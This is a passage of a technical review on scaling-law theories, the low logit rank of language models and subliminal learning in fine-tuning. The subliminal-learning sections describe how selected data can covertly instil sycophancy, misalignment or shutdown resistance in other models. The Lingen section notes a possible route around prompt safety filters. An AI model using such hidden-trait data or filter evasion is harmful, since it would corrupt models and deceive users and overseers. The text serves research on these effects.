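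They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the vectors stored for output tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The loss above a floor fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published fits. Both exponents are close to 1 but below it by about twice their margins of error.

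Wider models are usually deeper too, so these exponents mix the effects of width and depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss also falls roughly as one over the number of layers. It proposes that most layers make similar small corrections, whose errors average out, but acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same law. The number of parameters N grows as the width squared times the depth. If depth grows in proportion to the width m, N grows as m³, and the width and depth terms in the loss both become proportional to N^(−1/3). This exponent of 1/3 is very close to Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34 or 0.35. The result is attractive, but the theorists already knew Chinchilla's exponent when they derived theirs.

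*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows that the toy model's 1/m law holds only above a critical width. If an average of E out of n features are present at once, this width grows roughly as E log(n/E). With 10,000 features and an average of 50 present, it is about 265 times some constant. Below the critical width, the network drops many features, and extra width reduces the loss only slowly.

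In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that the measurements on open models do not establish what causes the loss throughout the network. Liu and colleagues examined overlaps only among the output vectors and treated each token as a feature. The overlaps and the loss could both fall as 1/m without one causing the other.

### Counting skills and dividing up a surface

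Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta. A network either has a given skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, or lacks it. The most common skills come first, and the skill ranked k is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After a network has learned n skills, the loss above the floor comes from all the rest:

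loss − floor ∝ (n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α) / α

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is α. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(α+1)), which gives a data exponent of α/(α+1). The theory therefore links two exponents that researchers can measure separately, and it predicts that the data exponent is smaller.

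Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents too messy to settle the matter, though the original Chinchilla fit was mildly encouraging. Its parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value was 0.28. The corrected fit is less favorable, because its parameter exponent implies a data exponent of 0.26 but the fitted value is 0.37, which is larger than the parameter exponent itself.

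The theory is appealing because it explains how loss can fall smoothly while new abilities appear suddenly. In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, networks learned each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, however, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues suggested that such tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

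"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to count the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly each would change a small network's weights in training. It took each group as a skill. Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implied that group sizes should fall with rank as a power of −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, so the agreement is almost no evidence for the theory.

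An older theory treats prediction as drawing a map. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, supposed that a network places its inputs on a smooth surface with d dimensions and divides the surface into about N small regions. Each region then has a side of length s = N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the correct answer by a flat piece within each region, its error is proportional to s². The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so

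loss − floor ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Halving the size of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, which would explain why progress is slow when d is large.

This theory did well where the researchers could control the dimension. They trained small networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the measured dimension matched 4 divided by the exponent. The same relationship held for a network that classified photographs. For language models, the exponent known at the time was 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-2. This does not contradict their inequality, because they had argued that the loss could fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the problem had a simple structure. But the formula would have predicted an exponent of 0.044 or less. The gap is wider with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34, which comes from a fit that allows for a floor on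 the loss and implies only 12 dimensions. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth surface.

### Why a power law cannot settle the question

All four theories predict power laws, but power laws also appear in systems without the features that some of the theories rely on. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 points and about 50,000 links. Neither the graph nor the walks contained any power law, yet the loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data. So a power law in the loss doesn't prove that skills have uneven frequencies or that correlations fade in a particular way.

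Matching the exponent's value isn't decisive either if a theorist can adjust the theory to fit it. A theorist can set the number of dimensions or the unevenness of skills to whatever value fits the loss curve, unless someone measures these quantities independently. Cagnetta and colleagues have the strongest case here because they measured β by counting tokens and γ by comparing context lengths.

Training models on different texts would help to distinguish the theories. In Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, the data exponent depends on the text. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues instead that the exponents are the same for a wide range of texts, one third for data and 1 for both width and depth, and that different text would change only the coefficients. The paper derives the data exponent from the way softmax slows learning as predictions become confident, and points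 out that both estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent are close to one third.

The existing evidence is mixed. TinyStories and WikiText gave different exponents, but the fits did not include a floor. The two theories may also apply to different situations, since Liu and Gore assume that every training step uses new text, while Cagnetta and colleagues consider how much a network can learn from a fixed amount of text. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained networks on progressively simpler imitations of web text, the data exponent stayed near 0.5. This supports a fixed exponent, though not the predicted value of one third. The parameter exponent rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed value for every kind of text.

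Researchers could test the quanta model against the superposition account by changing how common different skills are in the text. Michaud and colleagues' quanta model implies that the parameter exponent would change, while Liu and colleagues' superposition account implies that it would barely change unless the frequencies became very uneven. Shi and colleagues propose checking whether measured interference predicts the loss when researchers vary the width or the statistics of the features. To test Cagnetta and colleagues' formula further, researchers could choose several texts with very different values of γ and β, publish the predicted exponents, and only then train the networks and fit their loss curves, including a floor in the fit.

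## The low rank of the logit matrix

Another simple model describes all of a language model's outputs at once, while theories of scaling try to predict only the average loss. This model represents the language model as a table of logits, with a row for each text so far and a column for each possible continuation. The table is assumed to have low rank, which means that a much smaller set of numbers could reproduce most of it.

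The small table below has four contexts and four possible next tokens. Each row averages zero.

| Context | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | How to get the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 | A + B |
| D | 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 | A − B |

Every row is a mixture of rows A and B, and no single row would be enough to produce the others, so the rank is 2. The savings are greater for larger tables. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, but if its rank is 100, we can rebuild it from 2 million numbers: 100 rows, plus 100 weights for each row of the table.

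Adding a small random error to every entry would raise the rank of the small table to 4, although the table would still be very close to the original rank-2 one. For real data, it is therefore more useful to measure how well a low-rank table approximates the full one. The best rank-r approximation keeps the r strongest patterns, those with the largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

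### The softmax bottleneck

For a single next token, the rank of the table of logits is at most the network's width d, because each logit is an inner product of two vectors with d entries. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the true log-probabilities of a language have a rank above d + 1, a network of width d must get some contexts wrong, however well it is trained.

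They conjectured that natural language has a very high rank because predictions depend on context in many subtle ways. For instance, "Korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They designed a network that averages the probabilities from several softmaxes. The logarithm of such an average is not an inner product, so the bound does not apply to it.

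With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logit table of an ordinary network of width 400 had a rank of exactly 400. The new design reached 9,981 with a width of 280. As Yang and colleagues increased the number of softmaxes from 3 to 15, the rank rose from 6,467 to 9,981 and the loss fell from 4.07 to 4.02. As the theory implies, the design gave no advantage in networks that predict single characters, because their vocabulary is too small for the bottleneck to matter.

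The bottleneck also lets outsiders infer the width of commercial models from their outputs, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

### Longer continuations

In October 2025, Golowich and colleagues extended the table beyond a single next token to form the extended logit matrix. Each row is a history, meaning the text so far, and each column is a future, meaning a further piece of text, paired with one candidate for the token after it. The entry is the logit of that token when the future follows the history, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. With the history "The cook opened the" and the future "oven and took out a", one entry would be the logit of "pie" minus that average.

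If the columns cover all possible futures, each row contains everything needed to generate text after its history, because the probability of a continuation is a product of next-token probabilities. If the matrix has rank d, then d numbers are enough to capture everything about a history that affects what comes next.

The softmax bottleneck does not guarantee a low rank in the extended matrix. Suppose a network with a width of 1 and a two-token vocabulary produces a fixed pair of nonzero logits when a ten-token future exactly repeats a ten-token history, and zeros otherwise. Each of the 1,024 possible histories has nonzero logits for a different future, so no row is a linear combination of the others and the rank is 1,024. A low rank in the extended matrix would therefore reveal something about what language models have learned.

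### How quickly the patterns fade

Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 histories of 50 to 200 characters and up to 10,000 futures of at most about 150 characters from separate passages of Wikipedia. The full matrix would have had about 10 trillion entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 tokens that the language model rated most likely after that future alone. They tested four transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

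In every trained network, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is then proportional to

(r+1)^(−2α) + (r+2)^(−2α) + (r+3)^(−2α) + …

with one term for each remaining pattern. If α is above one half, this sum stays finite however large the matrix is. Some fixed rank then achieves any desired accuracy, and the error relative to the size of the matrix falls as r^(1/2 − α). If α is below one half, the sum grows without limit as the matrix grows, and the rank must grow in proportion to the number of rows. The number of possible histories rises exponentially with their length, so a rank that grew in proportion to it would make the description useless.

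The last column below follows from the formula for the relative error, assuming that the power law continues forever.

| Network | α | Increase in rank that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 230 million times |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 86,000 times |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 60,000 times |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 43,000 times |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 13,000 times |
| OLMo-1b before training | 0.374 | no fixed rank is enough |

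All the trained networks are above the threshold, but OLMo-7b is only just above it, so its fixed rank exists in principle but could be enormous in practice. If its singular values followed the power law exactly, the 100 strongest patterns would account for about 60 percent of the total squared size of a matrix with 10,000 rows, but only about 30 percent if the number of rows were unlimited. These shares leave out the strongest pattern, which Golowich and colleagues excluded from the fit.

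They expect the same power law to hold for much larger matrices, because the curves hardly changed when they used a matrix with a sixteenth as many entries. On other kinds of text, including code and scientific papers, OLMo-1b's exponent was between 0.539 and 0.598. But they note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, perhaps because a hump among the first few singular values then has less effect on the fit. OLMo-7b's exponent is only 0.036 above one half, so even a slow decline could take it below one half long before the matrix included every plausible text. The experiments are good evidence that a low-rank approximation is useful for short passages, but much weaker evidence that one fixed rank would work for all text.

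Other measures of error also fall steadily but slowly as the rank increases. Golowich and colleagues converted the approximated logits back into probabilities and computed their KL divergence from the original probabilities, which is the extra loss from using the approximation to predict text that the language model generates. This divergence fell roughly as a power law between ranks 5 and 500. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) later measured the average absolute error of the logits for OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures. This error fell as the rank to the power of −0.1, so increasing the rank tenfold reduces the error by only about 21 percent.

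The untrained network lacks the low-rank structure, so the architecture alone does not produce it. In OLMo-1b, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining and then rose slowly toward its final value. Golowich and colleagues do not explain why the structure appears so early.

### Relations between prompts

When a matrix has far fewer independent patterns than rows, many weighted sums of its rows are close to zero. Each such sum describes a relation between the texts those rows represent, much like the relation between the word vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Texts with similar rows also tend to have similar subjects. For example, the row for a passage about an airstrip in Nigeria was closest to the row for a passage about a Canadian air base that had become a municipal airport.

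Such relations might hold only for the futures the researchers chose. To check, Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens among all the futures, which made the futures nonsense, and recomputed the matrix. The strongest patterns across histories in the two matrices overlapped far more than random patterns would, so most relations that hold for nonsense futures also hold approximately for real ones.

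The patterns also overlapped between every pair of trained networks, including those from different developers and those pairing a transformer with Mamba. The overlap was much smaller when one of the networks was untrained. This suggests that many of the relations come from the language itself rather than any one network. The overlap may also help explain some effects of fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, a method for picking training data whose effects carry over to different models.

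### Generating text from other prompts

If a prompt's row is a weighted sum of other rows, it should be possible to use the same weights to continue the prompt without showing it to the language model. Golowich and colleagues call this procedure Lingen. It appends the text generated so far to each of the other histories, obtains the next-token logits for each, and takes their weighted sum. It then applies softmax, picks a token and repeats.

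They tested Lingen on OLMo-1b with 50 prompts from Wikipedia and generated five 15-token continuations of each. In one version, the 40,000 other histories were ordinary passages from Wikipedia. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens among these histories, and among the futures they used to find the weights. The table gives the total KL divergence from OLMo-1b's own probabilities over the 15 tokens, so lower is better.

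| Method | Ordinary histories | Shuffled histories |
|---|---|---|
| Lingen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| OLMo-1b at the end of its first training stage | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Lingen with weights based only on the next token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b shown only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

Even with shuffled histories, Lingen came closer to the finished network than an earlier version of that network did. The comparison with next-token weights is the most informative, because those weights use only the part of the matrix that the softmax bottleneck covers. With them, Lingen did well on the first token, but its text soon lost its connection to the prompt. With the full weights and ordinary histories, Lingen continued a sentence about an Oklahoma radio station by naming an owner and another station whose programs it carried. The continuations from shuffled histories were less fluent but usually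 still about radio.

However, the language model did process the prompt, though not during the generation step. To find the weights, the researchers needed its logits for the prompt followed by each of 10,000 futures. They expect a different network could supply the weights, since networks share many relations, but they did not test this. If it works, people might be able to get around safety filters that block harmful prompts.

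Lingen's success is also weak evidence of how low the rank is. The procedure could give each of 40,000 histories its own weight, so it did not have to describe the prompt with only a few hundred numbers.

### Input-switched affine networks

A language model with an exactly low logit rank is equivalent to a much simpler network, called an input-switched affine network (ISAN). Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed ISANs in 2017 as networks that would be easy to interpret. An ISAN keeps a state x, which is a list of d numbers, and has one matrix A_z for each token z. At every step it computes

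logits = B x

and, after softmax has given the probabilities and a program has picked token z,

new x = A_z x

An ISAN has no attention heads, and everything it retains from the text so far is in its state x, a vector of d numbers. If a history leaves the network in state x and the future consists of tokens u and v, the next logits are B A_v A_u x. The product B A_v A_u depends only on the future, and x depends only on the history, so the extended logit matrix has a rank of at most d. Golowich and colleagues also proved the converse for ISANs whose matrices may differ from one position to the next. If a model's extended logit matrix has a rank of at most d at every split between history and future, some such ISAN with d numbers in its state generates exactly the same probabilities.

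Despite their simplicity, ISANs can reproduce a single layer of the kind used in Mamba, if there are no nonlinear steps between layers. They can also copy a string of n random bits almost perfectly with a state of n + 1 numbers, by storing each bit in its own entry.

The copying example also suggests a limit to low-rank approximation. If a prompt lists 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts and a question can be about any of them, the logits can vary in 1,000 independent ways, so the rank must be at least 1,000. Large language models can look up facts in long prompts, but passages of 200 characters do not test this ability. Because prompts that require it are rare, a low-rank approximation could fail badly on them and still have a small average error.

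### Learning with samples and with queries

A language model can have a logit matrix of low rank and still be hard to learn from examples of its text. Suppose a program generates 100 random bits and then a final bit that indicates whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. The final bit is wrong a small fraction of the time. An ISAN can generate these strings with only two numbers in its state, (1, 0) for even and (0, 1) for odd, by swapping them whenever a one appears at a secret position. But someone who sees only the strings has to find the secret positions among 2^100 possible sets. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, and they believe that no efficient method exists for solving it.

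The task becomes easier if the learner can submit any text and receive the logits for the next token. Golowich and colleagues first proved that such a learner can efficiently imitate any ISAN. In their December 2025 paper, they extended the proof to language models whose logit rank is only approximately low.

Their algorithm keeps a set of histories and a set of futures on which to compare the histories' rows. It expresses new texts as weighted sums of these rows and checks the resulting logits against the real ones on freshly sampled futures. If the logits differ on a future, it adds that future to the set and starts again. Each added future adds a direction that the earlier ones missed, and with d dimensions this can happen only about d times for each text length. Updating the weights one token at a time could make them grow exponentially, so the algorithm solves for the weights at all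 positions together and keeps each weight between −2 and 2.

Computer scientists call such an algorithm efficient because the number of queries it needs grows as a polynomial, but the polynomial is very large. For texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens, a rank of d and an error of ε, the bound is roughly T^13 d^4 V^4 / ε^4 queries. With 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a rank of 100 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^49. Real runs may need far fewer, since such bounds are often loose.

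A more serious problem is that the theorem's main condition does not hold for the network Golowich and colleagues measured. The proof requires the average error of a rank-d approximation to be below about d^(−9.5), but the measured error for OLMo2-1b falls only as d^(−0.1). At rank 100, d^(−9.5) is 10^(−19) and d^(−0.1) is 0.63. They acknowledge the gap and ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on d.

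They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a network with 8 million parameters trained on short children's stories. The resulting model had a rank of 4,000 and wrote readable text, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". An ISAN of that rank would need a matrix of 16 million numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so each matrix would be twice the size of the original network.

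## Predicting what training data teaches without saying it

The low-rank description of language models has also led to predictions about subliminal learning, a fine-tuning effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls. They did this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the system prompt, but it began to name the owl as its favorite animal.

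Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Language models given the numbers could not identify the teacher's preferred animal.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats. A copy in which every weight could change named the cat as its favorite animal 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a copy whose training allowed only a very restricted adjustment.

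### One step toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same weights. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait in one small step of gradient descent, which changes its weights by Δ. Its outputs on some unrelated input then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student now takes one step of size η toward matching those outputs, its weights change by η JᵀJΔ. The inner product of the two changes is

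Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so whatever the input, the student moves either toward the teacher or at right angles to that direction, never away.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student are identical networks with two weights, a and b, that start at zero. Each network's preference for owls is 3a + b, and its output on a number task is a − b. One training step toward owls moves the teacher to a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, which raises its preference for owls by 1.0 and its number output by 0.2. Training the student only to match the teacher's number output moves it to a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, which raises its preference for owls by 0.2.

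Now suppose the student is a different network, whose number output is b − a. Training it to raise that output by 0.2 moves its weights to a = −0.1 and b = 0.1, which lowers its fondness for owls by 0.2. In a large network, the effect of each weight depends on all the others, so training a student to match a teacher whose weights differ from its own could strengthen or weaken the trait.

The theorem covers a single training step, but real students take hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs that nobody has trained. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learns to recognize digits just by matching the extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora found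 that the gradient for matching the teacher stayed weakly aligned with the gradient for recognizing digits throughout training, and that this alignment helped the student learn to recognize them.

### Different starting points

The theorem proves only that a shared start is enough for some transfer. Cloud and colleagues also found little transfer between different base models, which suggested that a shared start is necessary.

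*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Some versions started pretraining from the same random weights but read the text in a different order, and others read it in the same order but started from different weights. The researchers counted how often a student's probability of naming the animal was higher than that of all the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

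| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |

All four rows show far more successes than chance would produce, so the effect does not require a shared start, although a shared start greatly affects its size. The theorem concerns the weights when fine-tuning begins. Only the pairs in the first row share those weights, because different text orders lead to different weights by the end of pretraining. The large drop after the first row is therefore expected under the theorem. The theorem does not explain the small effects in the other rows, or why a shared collection of pretraining text helped slightly more than shared initial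 weights in Tang and colleagues' tests on OLMo models.

Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap between model families. They trained Qwen and Llama students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen students named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of answers, and the Llama students in only a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

### Adding up weak correlations

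Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from low logit rank instead of shared weights. The team included all three researchers behind the work on logit matrices. They assumed that the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p, under a system prompt s, is approximately an inner product:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The vector φ(s) depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) only on the prompt and response. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of vectors with about 10,000 entries. If ∅ stands for an empty system prompt, the instruction to love owls changes the log-probability of a response by v · ψ(p, r), where

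v = φ(owls) − φ(∅)

The behavior is now a direction, v, and each training example is a vector, ψ. Fine-tuning without a system prompt raises the total log-probability of n examples. In lecture notes with the same title, Syla and Li (2026) write this total as

φ(∅) · [ψ_1 + ψ_2 + … + ψ_n]

They assume that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅) and barely changes the example vectors. The easiest way to increase the total is to move φ(∅) in the direction of the sum of the example vectors. If that sum points partly along v, the model will behave somewhat as if it had the owl prompt, even though no single example has much to do with owls.

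Suppose v has length 1 and every example has a component of 0.02 along it. The rest of each example has a length of about 1 and points in a random direction. When n examples are added together, the components along v add up to 0.02n, while the random parts largely cancel, so their sum grows only as √n.

| Number of examples | Sum along v | Sum in other directions | Cosine between the whole sum and v |
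|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.89 |

About one random example in 44 has an overlap of 0.02 or more with v, because two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01.

Subliminal learning follows from this picture. The teacher writes its numbers under the owl prompt, so their average log-probability is higher with that prompt than without it. (The difference is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.) The examples therefore have a positive average component along v. This explanation came after Cloud and colleagues had published the effect.

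The account also implies two things that the gradient-step theorem does not. First, the teacher doesn't have to write anything, because a large ordinary dataset should already contain enough examples that lean slightly toward owls. Second, examples chosen with one model should also teach the preference to another if the two models have similar ψ vectors.

Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data. They scored each pair of responses, one preferred (r⁺) and one rejected (r⁻), by how much the system prompt strengthens the teacher's preference for r⁺:

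score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Under the log-linear assumption, this is approximately v · [ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)]. Keeping only the highest-scoring pairs is logit-linear selection.

They expected the method to work less well on ordinary fine-tuning examples, because those tend to share some other direction. If every example in the toy sum also had a component of 0.1 in a politeness direction, 10,000 of them would add up to 1,000 in that direction but only 200 toward owls. Preference pairs vary more in direction, partly because the subtraction cancels whatever the two responses have in common.

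### What the selected data did

Aden-Ali and colleagues selected subsets of existing preference datasets to teach several behaviors, leaving out examples directly related to them. Depending on the subset, student models mentioned a chosen animal more often, answered in another language although all the selected examples were in English, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The students had no special system prompt during the tests. The effects also appeared in model families other than the one that scored the data.

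In September 2026, a group at Stanford used the method on two other traits in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They scored 740,000 preference pairs with a small model, OLMo-2-1B, then selected 25,000 for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and another 25,000 for misalignment. They trained five students on each set: OLMo-2-1B itself and four unrelated models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both traits increased in all five students, compared with the same models before training and with models trained on random pairs.

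This is good support for the account, because another group had fixed the selection rule in advance and a random subset did not have the same effect. But the account predicts only the direction of the change, so a small increase would also have counted as a success. Transfer between model families was also less surprising because an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, had already reported that ordinary-looking text could pass positive sentiment about Catholicism, Stalin or New York City from one family to another. The more novel prediction was that the necessary examples already exist in data that nobody wrote for that purpose.

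The toy sum also implies that reversing every preference should reverse the effect. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. A neutral student wrote the number lists, and a copy of the same model that favored a particular animal only chose between them. Training the student on these choices raised its preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. The effects were clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

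The assumption that models share their ψ vectors seems to hold better for prose than for numbers, because the Llama students learned far less from Qwen's number lists than they should have if it held equally well for both. One possible reason is that prose keeps faint traces of meaning that any model can pick up. Feng and colleagues looked for such traces in a dataset designed to pass on a preference for Catholicism without mentioning it. About one example in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated the data again with a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often.

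The method may also work better for simple preferences than for complicated behavior. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for small datasets that would cause behaviors such as resisting shutdown. They found that methods based on subliminal learning, including logit-linear selection, worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviors. However, they used only about 150 examples per dataset, and they used ordinary fine-tuning data, for which Aden-Ali and colleagues had expected weaker results. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict side effects by reading examples from 64 datasets made with several methods, they identified a behavior correctly only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

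### The effect of adapter rank

Neither the theorem nor the log-linear account predicts how the fine-tuning method should affect the results. Most of the experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank matrix, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter can change each weight matrix along only one direction, a limit that full fine-tuning does not have.

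Nief and colleagues found that transfer first rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. But they had used the same learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined from there.

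They also found the opposite trend with preference pairs from logit-linear selection, where higher ranks gave more transfer. If both trends were right, the two kinds of data would need different explanations, but the log-linear account treats them as the same. The second trend depended on the task, however. It appeared when students wrote stories or answered everyday questions, but not when they named a favorite animal in one word. In a later paper from the same team, Feng and colleagues used more datasets and found that transfer from selected preference pairs stayed flat or fell as rank increased. Low-rank adapters also transferred the trait more strongly than full fine-tuning in both settings.

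Limiting how much the student can change usually strengthens transfer, though one might expect the opposite. A student with a rank-128 adapter, trained on 10,000 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, never named the cat. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, it named the cat 78 percent of the time. They suggest that a fondness for cats is a simple change to the network, and that restrictions steer training toward simple changes. Consistent with this, a more complicated trait, answering in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well at rank 1.

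More data has a similar effect. With 500,000 number lists, students acquired the preference at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Repeating lists helped less than adding new ones. High-rank students that saw 10,000 lists 40 times each learned less than students that saw 25,800 lists twice. The toy sum can explain this, because repeating the same examples 40 times makes the sum 40 times larger without changing its direction, whereas new examples bring the direction closer to v. The toy sum can't explain why high ranks need more examples, because it assumes that every student can follow the sum equally well.

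Students also differ in whether they learn the preference encoded in their training data. The Stanford group developed a program that searches for the system prompt that best fits a set of number lists. It often found a prompt naming the right animal, even when Llama students trained on the same lists had changed very little. Llama students did acquire the preference when the group added a few meaningless tokens to their system prompt or trained only the vectors that represent their input tokens.

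The exact system prompt also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on data from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 98 percent of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 1 percent of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. The log-linear account describes what happens to the vector for the prompt used in training, but does not predict whether the vectors for other prompts also change.

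### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removes the transfer. This is compatible with the log-linear account, in which an example's component along v also comes from positions where the system prompt changes the prediction.

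The signal may not always be so concentrated. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number came first. These random lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the teacher's system prompt acts like a steering vector, a direction added to the network's activations, and that the student learns nearly the same direction. When they removed the learned direction from students, more than half of the trait disappeared. The steering vector resembles v, but researchers can measure it inside the network.

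This account predicts that a student will acquire a stronger preference for an animal when the teacher's vector is better at making the original model prefer that animal. Blank and colleagues measured both effects for 16 animals and found a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. The vectors for four animals, including rabbits and frogs, had no effect, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals.

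Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for both rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model, using a rank-1 adapter and a higher learning rate. So a weak steering vector predicts that a trait will be hard to pass on with one training method, but another method may still work. Four groups, including Nief's, Feng's and Tang's, have also observed transfer with plain gradient descent, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' argument that it needs an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight.

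*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a steering vector from noisy measurements. In that model, an error that is barely noticeable in a single gradient step can dominate the result after many steps. This is another reason not to rely on the one-step theorem to predict the size of the effect.

### Small cues that add up in a prompt

A similar sum describes how irrelevant details in a prompt affect a model's answer, with no training at all. In August 2026, Boix-Adsera and Tessler, in *Model Hypnosis*, asked models questions with two possible answers, such as whether they preferred the number 5 or 7. Before the question came some irrelevant text, in which the researchers varied the animals in a list, the wording of a story, the position of typos or the values in a block of technical data. They fitted

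log-odds of one answer = constant + effect of cue 1 + effect of cue 2 + …

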